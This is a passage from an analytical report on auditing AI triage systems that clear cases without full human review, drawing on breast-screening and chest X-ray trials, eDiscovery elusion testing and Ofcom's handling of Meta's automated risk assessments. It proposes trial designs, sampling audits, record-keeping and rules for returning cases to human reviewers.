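The software labelled about 1% of examinations "extra-high risk". The radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, which suggests they did not simply follow the software.

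### Breast scans that nobody reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, used the same software as MASAI but, unlike MASAI, let it clear some examinations without a radiologist reading them. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the examinations of 31,301 women through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the AI cleared every examination that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

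The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, or 63.6%. The process using AI found 228 cancers, while radiologists working without it found 198. But it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit.

Radiologists also read the examinations the AI cleared, so the researchers could look for missed cancers among them. The two processes together found 252 cancers, according to OncoDaily's article of the same title. The AI process missed 24 of these. The AI had cleared 11, but more than half, 13, had gone to radiologists, who did not act on them. The triage therefore had a sensitivity of 95.6% (241 of 252), and the radiologists caught 94.6% of the cancers that reached them.

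*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI with 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 with AI and 54 without, which still favours the AI by a wide margin.

The triage's true sensitivity is probably below 95.6%, because the 252 cancers exclude any that the AI cleared and both radiologists missed. Some of these would show up later as interval cancers, but the trial could not use interval cancers to compare the two processes because each woman went through both.

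The choice of threshold matters here as it does in banking. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, researchers applied an AI's scores to 99,489 past examinations in Norway. Clearing scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 55.4% of the examinations and missed 15 of the 688 cancers found at screening. Also clearing scores of 6 and 7 would have removed another 15,297 examinations and missed six more cancers, or about one for every 2,550 readings saved. With these figures, a screening programme can debate whether the reduction in readings justifies the missed cancers.

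Regulators have begun to allow this kind of clearing, product by product. ScreenPoint Medical states that using Transpara without a reader is outside its clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its CE certificate, the approval a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. In September 2026 another company, Vara, got a CE certificate that lets its software report normal breast scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review, as Blake reported in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026). The Spanish results aren't evidence of how well Vara's software works.

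### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Oxipit's ChestLink was the first AI to receive a CE mark for reporting chest X-rays on its own, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). It issues a report only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The figures for Denmark come from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and the others come from Oxipit's own material, including *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*.

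| Patients | Share of abnormal X-rays sent to a radiologist | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients and outpatients | 99.1% | 7.8% |
| Finnish primary care patients | 99.8% | about 18% |
| A city clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania | 99.9% | 26% |

The share cleared depends heavily on who the patients are. Most of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, so even a perfect system could have cleared only about 28% of them.

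Only the Kaunas figures describe ChestLink in routine use. How far the 99.9% figure can be relied on depends on how many of the cleared X-rays a radiologist later read.

Other systems clear more. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of published tests, found that the systems cleared 42.3% of X-rays on average, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%. Radiologists' own sensitivity ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on experience and the disease. By this measure, requiring the AI to miss nothing would hold it to a standard that radiologists don't meet.

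However, the number of misses doesn't show how serious they are. In a second Danish study, an AI set to at least 98% sensitivity missed fewer critical findings than the original radiologists' reports had. But RSNA reported that the AI's mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. The lead researcher thought this was because radiologists, unlike the AI, consider the patient's circumstances. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is correctly read as normal.

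In the UK, a human operator must sign every X-ray report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that the law prohibits autonomous reporting. They add that radiologists have not agreed on what counts as a normal chest X-ray.

The UK allows AI to clear some skin lesions. When a family doctor suspects skin cancer, the patient goes onto an urgent pathway. Software called DERM can then examine photographs of the lesion and take the patient off the pathway if it classifies the lesion as harmless. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, DERM has a CE mark in Class III, the highest-risk class. Its maker says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that the software may make clinical decisions without oversight.

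The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, was more cautious. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), it recommended DERM for only three years, while the company gathers more evidence. Services must monitor DERM's performance regularly. A health professional must review the lesions of people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. NICE checks every year whether the company is producing the evidence and can withdraw the recommendation if it is not.

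The rule on skin colour works like a mandatory trigger. NICE imposed it even though the limited data suggested that DERM was accurate on darker skin too. A company could treat a new kind of product the same way, sending every example to a person until it has tested the AI on enough of them.

RatedDoctor's *NICE Approves AI Tool to Triage Skin Cancer* puts DERM's cancer detection rate at 97% and its negative predictive value for melanoma at 99.8%. The second figure is the share of cleared cases that are not melanoma. It is weak evidence that DERM misses few melanomas, since the share can be high even with many misses when melanoma is rare.

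Regulators sometimes accept lower sensitivity than this. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people, an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease met the FDA's targets with a sensitivity of 87.2%. It missed about one in eight people who had the disease.

### Misses that an average hides

In Córdoba, 9 of the 11 cancers that the AI wrongly cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Tomosynthesis accounted for fewer than half of all examinations. Among cleared cases, misses were about five times as common in tomosynthesis as in ordinary mammograms. Eleven misses are too few to be sure of the ratio, but they are a good reason to test a separate threshold for tomosynthesis.

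In MASAI, the AI process found more cancers overall than standard screening but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. This may be a weakness of the AI process, or the difference may be due to chance.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. The AI matched or beat the first human reader in most groups, but among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity its sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower. Few of these women had cancer, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI was really worse for them. An AI can therefore perform worse for a small group for a long time before there are enough cases to show it.

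The same researchers then ran the AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. At the two screening services, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Because false alarms show up at once, the researchers noticed within about two weeks and changed the threshold. If the scores had drifted the other way, recalls would have fallen, which a busy clinic might have welcomed. The missed cancers would have emerged over the following years.

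The most useful screening result for anyone who audits triage is that an AI's measured sensitivity depends on which cancers are counted. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they followed the women for 39 months and counted every cancer diagnosed in that time, it was 54.1%, and the first human reader's was 43.7%. Some of the later cancers were probably not visible on the original scan, so the lower figures understate how well the AI and the reader did. But a company that measures its AI only against harms its reviewers caught is calculating the equivalent of the 91.3% figure.

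### How product review differs

Breast cancer looks much the same from one year to the next, so old mammograms are a fairly good guide to new ones. Even so, Google's AI recalled far more women when the images came from a newer model of X-ray machine. Products change much more than X-ray machines do, and past reviews would have included no good match for the first AI companion. The team that wants to launch a product also writes its description, so it could make the product look less risky than it is, which a patient can't do with a mammogram.

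Screening programmes know roughly how many cancers to expect, so the MASAI trial's researchers could calculate beforehand that they needed 100,000 women. A company that reviews products may have no good estimate of how many risky products to expect.

Follow-up is also harder for risk reviews than for medical screening. A tumour that screening misses is usually found later, and a pathologist can confirm what it is. But someone whose location a company leaked may never find out, or may never connect the leak with a product change. People may also disagree about whether a harm was serious. Two years without a known problem is therefore weaker evidence that a product was safe to launch than that a patient was free of cancer when screened.

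Finally, medicine mostly separates those who sell the AI from those responsible for the patients. ScreenPoint Medical made the software used in MASAI, university and hospital researchers ran the trial with money from cancer charities and the government, and the Swedish health service remained responsible for the women. The separation isn't always complete, since Google employees helped write the study of Google's AI. Meta, by contrast, builds the system, runs the reviews, profits from faster launches and has the legal duty under the FTC order.

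Because of these differences, medical results such as the 29% rise in detection and the 95.6% sensitivity don't predict how a language model will perform on product proposals. Several of the methods still apply, including separate thresholds for different kinds of case and a full review for anything the software fails to score.

Hospitals can also run an AI triage system silently before letting it decide anything. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this at five NHS hospital sites in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit similarly recommends starting with past X-rays, then having staff monitor the AI's draft reports before it works alone.

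MASAI also suggests an alternative to clearing low-rated cases unread, which is to have a person review them briefly. The invented company's 50 reviewers had 80,000 hours a year before triage. If they spent one hour on each of the 18,000 low-rated cases and 13 hours on each of the 2,000 high-rated ones, they would need 44,000 hours. That is a 45% saving, close to MASAI's, and a person would still look at every case. The analogy is loose because MASAI cut the number of readers and did not ask anyone to read faster. An hour might be too little to review a low-rated case.

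### A MASAI for product reviews

A trial could copy most of MASAI's design.

| Part of the trial | MASAI | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assign at random | Women, after the X-ray | Product changes, after the team submits its form, with related changes kept together |
| Standard process | Two radiologists | Two reviewers |
| AI process | One radiologist for most scans, two for the riskiest | One reviewer for most changes, two for the riskiest |
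| Cases the AI can't process | Standard process | Standard process |
| Main measure | Cancers that appear before the next screening | Serious harms that appear within two years of launch |
| Who decides what counts | Pathologists | An outside panel that doesn't know which process a product went through |

Changes should be assigned to a group only after the team has submitted its form, because teams might otherwise write differently for the AI. Reviewers should also be assigned to each process at random, so that the best ones don't all end up on one side. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session. Mandatory triggers would apply in both groups, and a person would review every change, so neither group would have changes cleared without anyone reading them, which is what makes automation legally doubtful.

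A company would struggle to run a large enough trial on its own. In the running example, reviewers who see everything miss 40 serious harms in 20,000 cases, or 2 per 1,000. That is close to the rate of interval cancers in MASAI's standard group, so the company would need about as many cases as MASAI to get an equally clear result. Collecting 100,000 cases would take about five years, and the trial would take about ten if only half of the missed harms were discovered. By then the company would have replaced the AI several times. Companies with similar products could pool their cases, or a regulator could organise the trial for them.

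A single company can start with a paired trial like the one in Córdoba. For a year, people fully review all 20,000 cases while the AI scores the same cases without reviewers seeing the results. Suppose the reviewers find 160 serious harms and the AI would have cleared 8 of those cases. Its estimated sensitivity is then 95%, with a plausible range of about 90% to 98%. The paired trial can't reveal harms that both the AI and the reviewers miss, so the longer randomised trial is still worth running. The paired trial costs little while people are still reviewing every case, but a company that has already cut most of its reviewers would have to hire them back to run it.

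The company should publish the plan before the trial starts, including what it will count as a serious harm and how many extra misses it would accept. An outside group should analyse the results and be able to stop the trial early if the AI process is clearly letting more harm through. The reviewers should not see interim results, because they might become less careful if the AI seemed to be doing well. In MASAI, the principal investigator was the only participating radiologist who knew the first results before enrolment ended.

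## Checking the cases the system cleared

A trial like MASAI measures one version of a system over one period. After that, the company needs to keep checking the 18,000 cases a year that nobody fully reviews, because its ordinary work won't reveal which ones the system wrongly cleared. Even when a wrongly cleared change does harm, the company won't find out unless someone notices, complains and reaches an employee who can connect the complaint with the change.

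Reviewers' experience can also mislead them. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. But 79% of the documents they found were relevant, so the search probably seemed to be going well. Risk reviewers are in a similar position because they see harmful cases in their queue every week but never see the harmful cases the system cleared.

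The most direct remedy is a cleared-case audit, in which people fully review a random sample of cleared cases to estimate how many misses remain.

### Running the audit

1. Draw the sample at random from the complete list of cleared cases. Someone outside the team that runs the AI should do this and keep a record of the draw, so that nobody can quietly redraw an awkward sample. Nobody should remove cases for being obviously trivial, because that judgement is what the audit is testing. If the company draws cases every week, before they launch, auditors can still stop a harmful product.
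2. Hide the AI's rating and its draft, and mix the sample with escalated cases. An auditor who knows that the system cleared a case will expect to find nothing.
3. Review each case in full. Auditors need the design documents, a working version of the product and the chance to question the team. If they read only the form, they will repeat any mistake that the form caused.
4. Have a second expert confirm each apparent miss, then estimate the total number of misses, with an interval.
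5. Trace each miss to its cause. The team may have left something off the form, the model may have misjudged a complete form, or someone may have switched off a rule that should have escalated the case.
6. Correct the cause, search the other cleared cases for the same fault, and draw a fresh sample. If auditors find three misses and the estimate is 42, fixing those three products leaves about 39 others.

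### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditors find no misses at all. Let *N* be the number of cleared cases, *n* the number in the sample and *m* the number of misses. Each miss has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of being left out. The chance that the sample leaves out every miss is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*. To rule out *m* or more misses at 95% confidence, the company needs a sample so large that it would include none of them at most 5% of the time:

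(1 − *n*/*N*)^*m* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)).

For 40 misses, 0.05^(1/40) is about 0.928, so the sample must include 7.2% of the 18,000 cleared cases, or about 1,300. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumptions of three hours and twenty minutes per low-rated case and 1,600 hours a year per reviewer.

| Misses ruled out | System that would leave this many | Cases to audit, if none is a miss | Full-time auditors |
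|---|---|---|---|
| 180 or more | Picking cases by lot | About 300 | 0.6 |
| 40 or more | AI with 80% sensitivity | About 1,300 | 2.7 |
| 10 or more | AI with 95% sensitivity | About 4,700 | 9.7 |

A company that audits 300 cases and finds nothing wrong has shown only that its AI is better than choosing cases for review at random. Ruling out even 10 misses would take nearly all the time of the ten reviewers left after the 80% staff cut in the earlier example. Most companies will have to settle for roughly the level of assurance in the middle row and look for other evidence that the system performs better than that.

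If the auditors do find misses, they can estimate the total by scaling up. Three misses in 1,300 cases suggest about 42 in 18,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 10 to about 120. The company should report the whole interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample may contain none of the items a search missed, misleadingly suggesting that the search found everything.

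### When auditors miss harms too

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every harmful case they read. If they recognise only a share *a* of them, the chance of finding any given miss falls from *n*/*N* to *an*/*N*, and the company has to divide the sample size by *a* to get the same assurance. If auditors catch 80% of harmful cases, the company needs to sample about 1,620 cases to rule out 40 misses. If it still samples 1,300, a clean result rules out only 51 or more misses.

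Real auditors could easily be worse than that. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analysed a project in which junior lawyers marked as irrelevant 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant. If risk auditors missed 34% of harms, a clean sample of 1,300 would only rule out 62 or more misses.

Auditors would probably do worse on harms the system missed than on harms in general, because a harm that didn't show on the form may also be hard for a person to see. Testing auditors on planted cases may therefore give too high a value for *a*.

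Auditors can also see harm where there is none. The expert in that project rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked as relevant. If auditors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, a sample of 1,300 would produce about 13 false misses, several times the number of real ones in the example, so a second expert should confirm each miss. The company should also define serious harm in writing before the audit starts. Otherwise, managers can dismiss each miss by arguing that the harm wasn't serious.

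### The elusion test in litigation

For more than a decade, lawyers have been sampling the documents that their software set aside. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of documents, so its lawyers use software to set aside those that look irrelevant. They can then review a random sample of these to estimate "elusion", the share that are actually relevant. This elusion test is the closest established equivalent of auditing the cases that an AI triage system cleared.

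In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), a sex discrimination case, a US court approved this kind of software, apparently for the first time. The defendant had about three million emails and other documents and proposed to review only the 40,000 that the software ranked highest, at a cost of about $200,000. The judge called this a "pig in a poke" because the stopping point should depend on how many relevant documents would be left behind. Under the plan he accepted, the defendant's lawyers would finish by reviewing a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents and would show them to the plaintiffs. If the software was still behaving oddly, he could order more rounds of training.

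A sample of 2,399 gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to such talk of margins and argues that people should simply say they took a random sample of about 2,400. The margin is especially misleading for rare harms. Two percent of 18,000 cases is 360, which is more than all the seriously harmful cases the invented company has in a year. Yet a sample of 2,400 with no misses would rule out 21 or more misses among the 18,000, at the same 95% confidence. A company should therefore publish the size of its sample and the number of misses in it.

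It should not borrow litigation's limits on elusion either. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a 2026 case, agreed to sample the documents that AI excluded and expected elusion of no more than 3%. The invented company's system could clear all 200 harmful cases and still meet that limit, because its elusion rate would be only about 1.1%.

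Lawyers also measure recall, their word for sensitivity. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide from a maker of review software, recommends estimating both and notes that government regulators often ask for recall. Estimating it properly takes more than a sample of the discards. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), a court ordered any party that used such software to draw three random samples:

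- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that human reviewers had marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review

A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. Scaling up each sample gives the number of relevant documents in each group. Recall is the number in the first group divided by the total for all three.

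The second group also matters for risk review. In the earlier example, the AI with 95% sensitivity clears 10 harmful cases, and reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful cases escalated to them approve another 38. An audit limited to cleared cases would miss those 38, so the company should also sample the escalated cases that its reviewers approved.

The chicken order treated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not proof of one, because it also mattered whether the missed documents contained anything new and important. There is still no official minimum recall rate. LexBlog's *EDRM's TAR Guidelines* (2019) describes professional guidelines under which there is no objectively acceptable recall rate, and the parties weigh what further review would find against its cost.

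A search that misses a fifth or more of the relevant documents often still finds more than people do when they read everything. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which human reviewers found 59.3% of the relevant documents on average. A missed email also often repeats something in an email that the lawyers did find. *FOMO* (2021) estimates that at 70% recall, there is only a 3.6% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from those found. The estimate assumes that a topic is equally common in both groups, which would not be true if the software tended to miss a particular topic. Misses are much less acceptable in a risk review, because catching one dangerous feature doesn't protect people from another.

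### Language models as document reviewers

Courts have begun to see cases in which a language model makes the final decision. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn used one to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not object, but they asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn had handed over. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the side holding the discarded documents can measure elusion. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the ruling with the Cerebras case, where the parties had agreed to exchange much the same figures. An outsider who wants to see a company's audit results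 should secure a written right to them before the automated reviews begin.

The law firm Redgrave drew on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation to test the kind of tool LinkedIn used. It reported recall of 87.7% for the language model and 64.4% for a process using older machine learning. Cormack and Grossman reply that the comparison is unfair because the older process counted a document as found only if junior lawyers also marked it relevant, while the language model's decisions were final. With the lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 59.5% for the language model and 64% for the older software. Without the filter, recall was 88% for the language model and 97.2% for the older software, which selected about three-quarters of the collection to reach that figure.

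Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the argument, since they hold the trademark on a rival method that also did well in their analysis, but their point about the filter is right. The test covered only one lawsuit. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the language model's recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 78% to 94%. Lawyers had also told the model what to look for. The result is therefore decent evidence that language models can find harms a company has already described, but weak evidence about novel risks.

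### Cheaper checks and their blind spots

Auditors find more misses per case if they concentrate on cleared cases just below the escalation threshold, as banks do. In the earlier breakdown of the 80% system, 30 of the 40 misses were among the 2,000 cleared cases nearest the threshold. A random sample of 1,300 would find about three misses. Taking 650 cases from those 2,000 and 650 from the other 16,000 would find about ten. Auditors would have to scale up the results from the two groups separately, since each sampled case represents about three cases in the first group and about 25 in the second. They would also learn less about the low scores. Finding no miss in 650 of the 16,000 rules out only 73 or more misses there, and that group would include any unfamiliar harm that the model scored very low. A smaller random sample across all scores is the part of the audit to protect when money is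 short.

Planted cases can test the AI as well as the reviewers. The company submits invented proposals with a known serious harm and counts how many the system escalates. If it escalates all 59 out of 59, its sensitivity on cases like those is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Establishing this with planted cases takes far less work than auditing thousands of harmless cases. However, the employees who write the proposals can only include harms they have thought of, and they may describe those harms more candidly than a product team would.

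In parallel human review, people review every change in one part of the business without seeing the AI's ratings. For example, they might read every change to the app's messaging features for three months. They can notice when two changes that are harmless separately create a risk together. A random sample almost never reveals this, because a 7% sample includes both changes only about 0.5% of the time. But if there are 400 changes in those months and 1% are seriously harmful, reviewers will see about four harmful cases, too few to estimate the system's sensitivity. Reviewers also learn little about the rest of the company.

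Incident tracing works backward from a known problem. When users complain, a journalist calls or an engineer finds a leak, investigators should identify every change that contributed and find out how each was cleared. They need the original form, the model's output and the threshold in use when the change was cleared. They should then search for live products with the same weakness, because the affected product may be only one of several. The investigators should not belong to the team that launched the product or the team that runs the AI.

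An incident proves that a harm got through, but many harms are never discovered, so a year without incidents is very weak evidence that none did. Tracing incidents is also more likely to find harms that are visible and easy to blame on a single product.

### Retesting after the model changes

Replacing or updating the model, or rewording its instructions, can change which cases the system clears. The company should keep a set of fully reviewed past cases, both harmful and harmless, and test each new version of the system on it before using that version for real decisions. Someone should read every harmful case that the old version escalated and the new one cleared, even if the totals match. If both versions escalate 190 of 200 harmful cases, the new one may still miss five that the old one caught.

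The new version can also rescore last year's cleared cases. If it gives 300 of them a high rating, reviewers should look at those products, some of which will be live. This is an easy way to find old misses, but the new version may miss some of the same risks as the old one. If engineers keep adjusting the instructions until the system passes the 200-case test set, they have fitted it to those cases, and the company needs new ones.

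Suppliers sometimes change a model without much notice. The contract should keep the model version fixed, and running a few dozen standard cases every day will show whether the scores have changed. The Cerebras agreement required each side to identify the AI model's version and to disclose any later change to the model's instructions within three business days. A company could require its AI team to report changes to the auditors in the same way.

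Frequent updates increase the number of cases the company must audit, because a clean sample from the old version is not evidence about the new one. If the company changes models every quarter, each version clears about 4,500 cases. To rule out a miss rate of 40 in 18,000, it must audit nearly 1,200 cases each quarter. Over the year, that is almost four times as many as it would audit if it updated annually.

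### Records to keep

All of these checks depend on being able to reconstruct a clearance years later. For every case, the company should keep:

- the form as the team submitted it, any part that AI drafted, and all later changes
- the model version, its instructions and settings, and its full output
- the threshold and rules in force that day, and which rules the case met
- links to related changes and to the software that launched

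For each audit, the company should also keep the list it sampled from, how it drew the sample, each auditor's first opinion, any later change of mind, and what it did about each miss.

In a December 2026 memo, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memo creates no new legal duty, but it directs prosecutors to ask whether it was reasonable for a company to choose "zero data retention", under which an AI supplier doesn't store prompts or outputs. A company with such a contract can still keep its own copies.

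The records should last as long as the product is in use, plus a few years for harms to emerge. Once its postponed duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require some logs to be kept for at least six months, as Robinson (2026) explains in *When the agent becomes a witness*. Six months would be too short to trace most incidents.

### Rules for returning cases to people

The company should decide in advance which audit results will end automatic clearance for a category of cases, because once a miss turns up in a popular product, managers will find reasons to call it a one-off. The chicken order is a useful precedent. It required the party to continue its review and, if warranted, repeat the test when samples showed that the discards still contained a substantial number of important documents.

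A rule that stops the system after one miss would be too sensitive. The table shows how often different rules would stop a system in a year if auditors read 1,300 of the 18,000 cleared cases and recognise every miss in the sample.

| Stop when auditors find | If the system left 10 misses | If it left 40 misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 miss | 53% | 95% |
| At least 2 | 16% | 79% |
| At least 3 | 3% | 56% |

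Stopping at one miss would halt the better system in about half of all years. Waiting for three would let the worse one continue almost as often. A company can use two as its limit for the whole system and have stricter rules for the gravest harms and for repeated mistakes:

| Event | What returns to people | When automation can resume |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed miss that could have led to death or serious injury | Every case with the same features, immediately | After the company corrects the cause and tests the correction on new cases |
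| Two misses with the same cause, from any check | The whole category | After people have fully reviewed enough cases alongside the AI to rule out the company's limit on misses |
| Two misses with different causes in a year's audit | Cases near the threshold, through a lower threshold | After a fresh random sample meets the limit |
| A change of model without a retest | Everything | After the retest |
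| An audit more than a month behind schedule | Everything the audit covers | When auditors catch up |

The last rule is needed because a company that has cut its reviewers will be tempted to postpone the audit, and without the audit no one would see the misses again. The head of the audit should be able to stop the system from clearing cases in a category without anyone else's approval, but resuming should require approval from the same independent committee that approves a higher threshold. Live products that the system cleared in the affected category should also go back to reviewers, starting with those that have the most users.

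Some categories are too small for sampling to help. Suppose the system clears 900 changes a year that involve health data, and the company wants to rule out two or more misses. Auditors would have to read about 700 of the 900. It would be simpler to make health data a mandatory trigger for human review.

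## Getting a regulator to accept automated review

A company may not know whether its regulator will accept automated review, even if it tests its AI, audits the cleared cases and gives its reviewers real power. Few regulators have addressed the question publicly. The clearest answer so far comes from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, after campaigners complained about Meta.

### Ofcom and the campaigners' letter

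On 6 June 2025, after Allyn and Bond had reported Meta's plans, 24 organisations and experts wrote to Ofcom's chief executive. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, organised the letter. The foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025) asks Ofcom to say publicly that a risk assessment will not normally meet the Online Safety Act's "suitable and sufficient" standard if automation produced all or most of it.

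The letter also suggests that Meta might have to assess the change to its review process as a risk in itself, because the Act requires a company to consider its own governance when it assesses risk. This argument applies even if the AI reviews well. The assessment would make Meta write down how the switch affects its chance of missing a harm.

Ofcom said it was considering the campaigners' concerns and would respond in due course, according to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025). Meta said the campaigners' letter deliberately misstated its approach and that it was not using AI to make decisions about risk. Ofcom also said that services should tell it who completed, reviewed and approved each assessment. *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025) gives a stricter version of Ofcom's position, in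 which those staff must sign the assessment.

Ofcom does not appear to have published a formal reply to the letter, but on 19 June two of its officials said that platforms can use AI to help complete the assessments as long as humans are involved and remain accountable (Figueiredo, 2025, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*). Six months later, the Molly Rose Foundation complained in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) that Ofcom had said it was "relaxed" about Meta using generative AI if the assessments met the legal standard. That is a critic's paraphrase, but it fits what the officials said.

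Ofcom has therefore accepted AI assistance in principle and has not adopted the presumption against automation that the campaigners wanted. The two sides may disagree less than it seems. In Molly Rose Foundation's *Charities speak out against Meta’s plans to automate risk assessments*, the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, asked for assessments "with expert human oversight", which Ofcom's officials could probably have endorsed. Neither side has said how much oversight is enough.

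Ofcom's officials, as reported, also didn't say whether a company may let software alone decide that a change is not significant. This is the case that matters most for triage. People can easily read a provider's main assessments, which are long documents, before signing them. But the Act also requires a further assessment before any significant change, and if an AI decides that a change is not significant, there is no further assessment for anyone to complete, review or approve.

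The current guidance, Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), lets providers use their own method, but they must justify a separate rating for each of 18 kinds of illegal content, using evidence about how people use the service. The record should name who is responsible for the assessment, who completed it and who approved it. It should also explain how the provider carried out the assessment, so a provider that used AI should describe what the AI did. Ofcom can fine a provider that fails to carry out a suitable assessment up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

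### What Ofcom found in the first year

Ofcom collected 104 risk assessment records in 2025 and found "notable issues" in how providers had made them (*Online Safety Risk Assessments*, 2025). *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that 69 of the 104 did not name a responsible person. *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, by the risk software company Resolver, reports that 29% of the illegal content records and 44% of the children's records named someone. A company has a weak case for claiming that "a human remains accountable" if its records don't name that person.

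The ratings were also suspiciously low. Some services may well be low-risk, but none rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025). The Molly Rose Foundation cites research in which more than a third of teenagers had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

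This is partly because several providers had found no sign of a harm and took that as evidence that the risk was low. Nicole Nolan of Ofcom told a Resolver event that providers should choose a higher rating when they lack evidence. According to Wiggin's *What can we learn*, Ofcom also gave the good example of a video games company that had moderation and user controls but still rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high, because of its size and the number of reports about voice chat.

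People presumably wrote most of these assessments, so human authorship doesn't guarantee a sound rating. The records also aren't good training data, because a model trained on them would learn to rate suicide content as low-risk. Following Nolan's advice, a triage system should be more likely to send a case to a person when information is missing. Katten notes that many records also failed to explain how the provider would assess new features. A triage system would be used in those assessments.

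Ofcom mostly responded with pressure rather than fines. It told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or further information. Ofcom gave one of them, Snap, a last chance to improve its assessment of Snapchat instead of opening a formal investigation. Snap submitted a new version on 1 December 2025, and Ofcom closed the matter, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025).

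In April 2026, Ofcom sent 30 providers legally binding demands for more than 70 assessments of 43 services, due by 31 July (Ofcom, *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design*, 2026). It had already said in a 2025 bulletin that it would want the name of the person responsible and would monitor whether providers assess risks before significant changes, such as adding AI features (Ofcom, 2025). A provider that automates its product reviews should expect questions about both.

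The public will see little of this. When someone asked for Meta's children's assessments, Ofcom refused because the law forbids it to disclose information about a business without consent. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the regulator had not penalised Meta for failing to complete an assessment. The largest services must publish summaries of their findings, but these need not show how software sorted the cases.

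### Regulators that have not taken a position

The FTC does not appear to have said whether a company may use AI to run the reviews that an FTC order requires. In a letter about Meta's chatbot advertising, published by EPIC, 36 groups asked the FTC to confirm publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessments and to publish its findings. They also complained that the FTC had put on hold its 2023 proposal to tighten its order against Meta. The FTC may have examined the automated reviews in private, but that would not tell other companies whether they may automate theirs.

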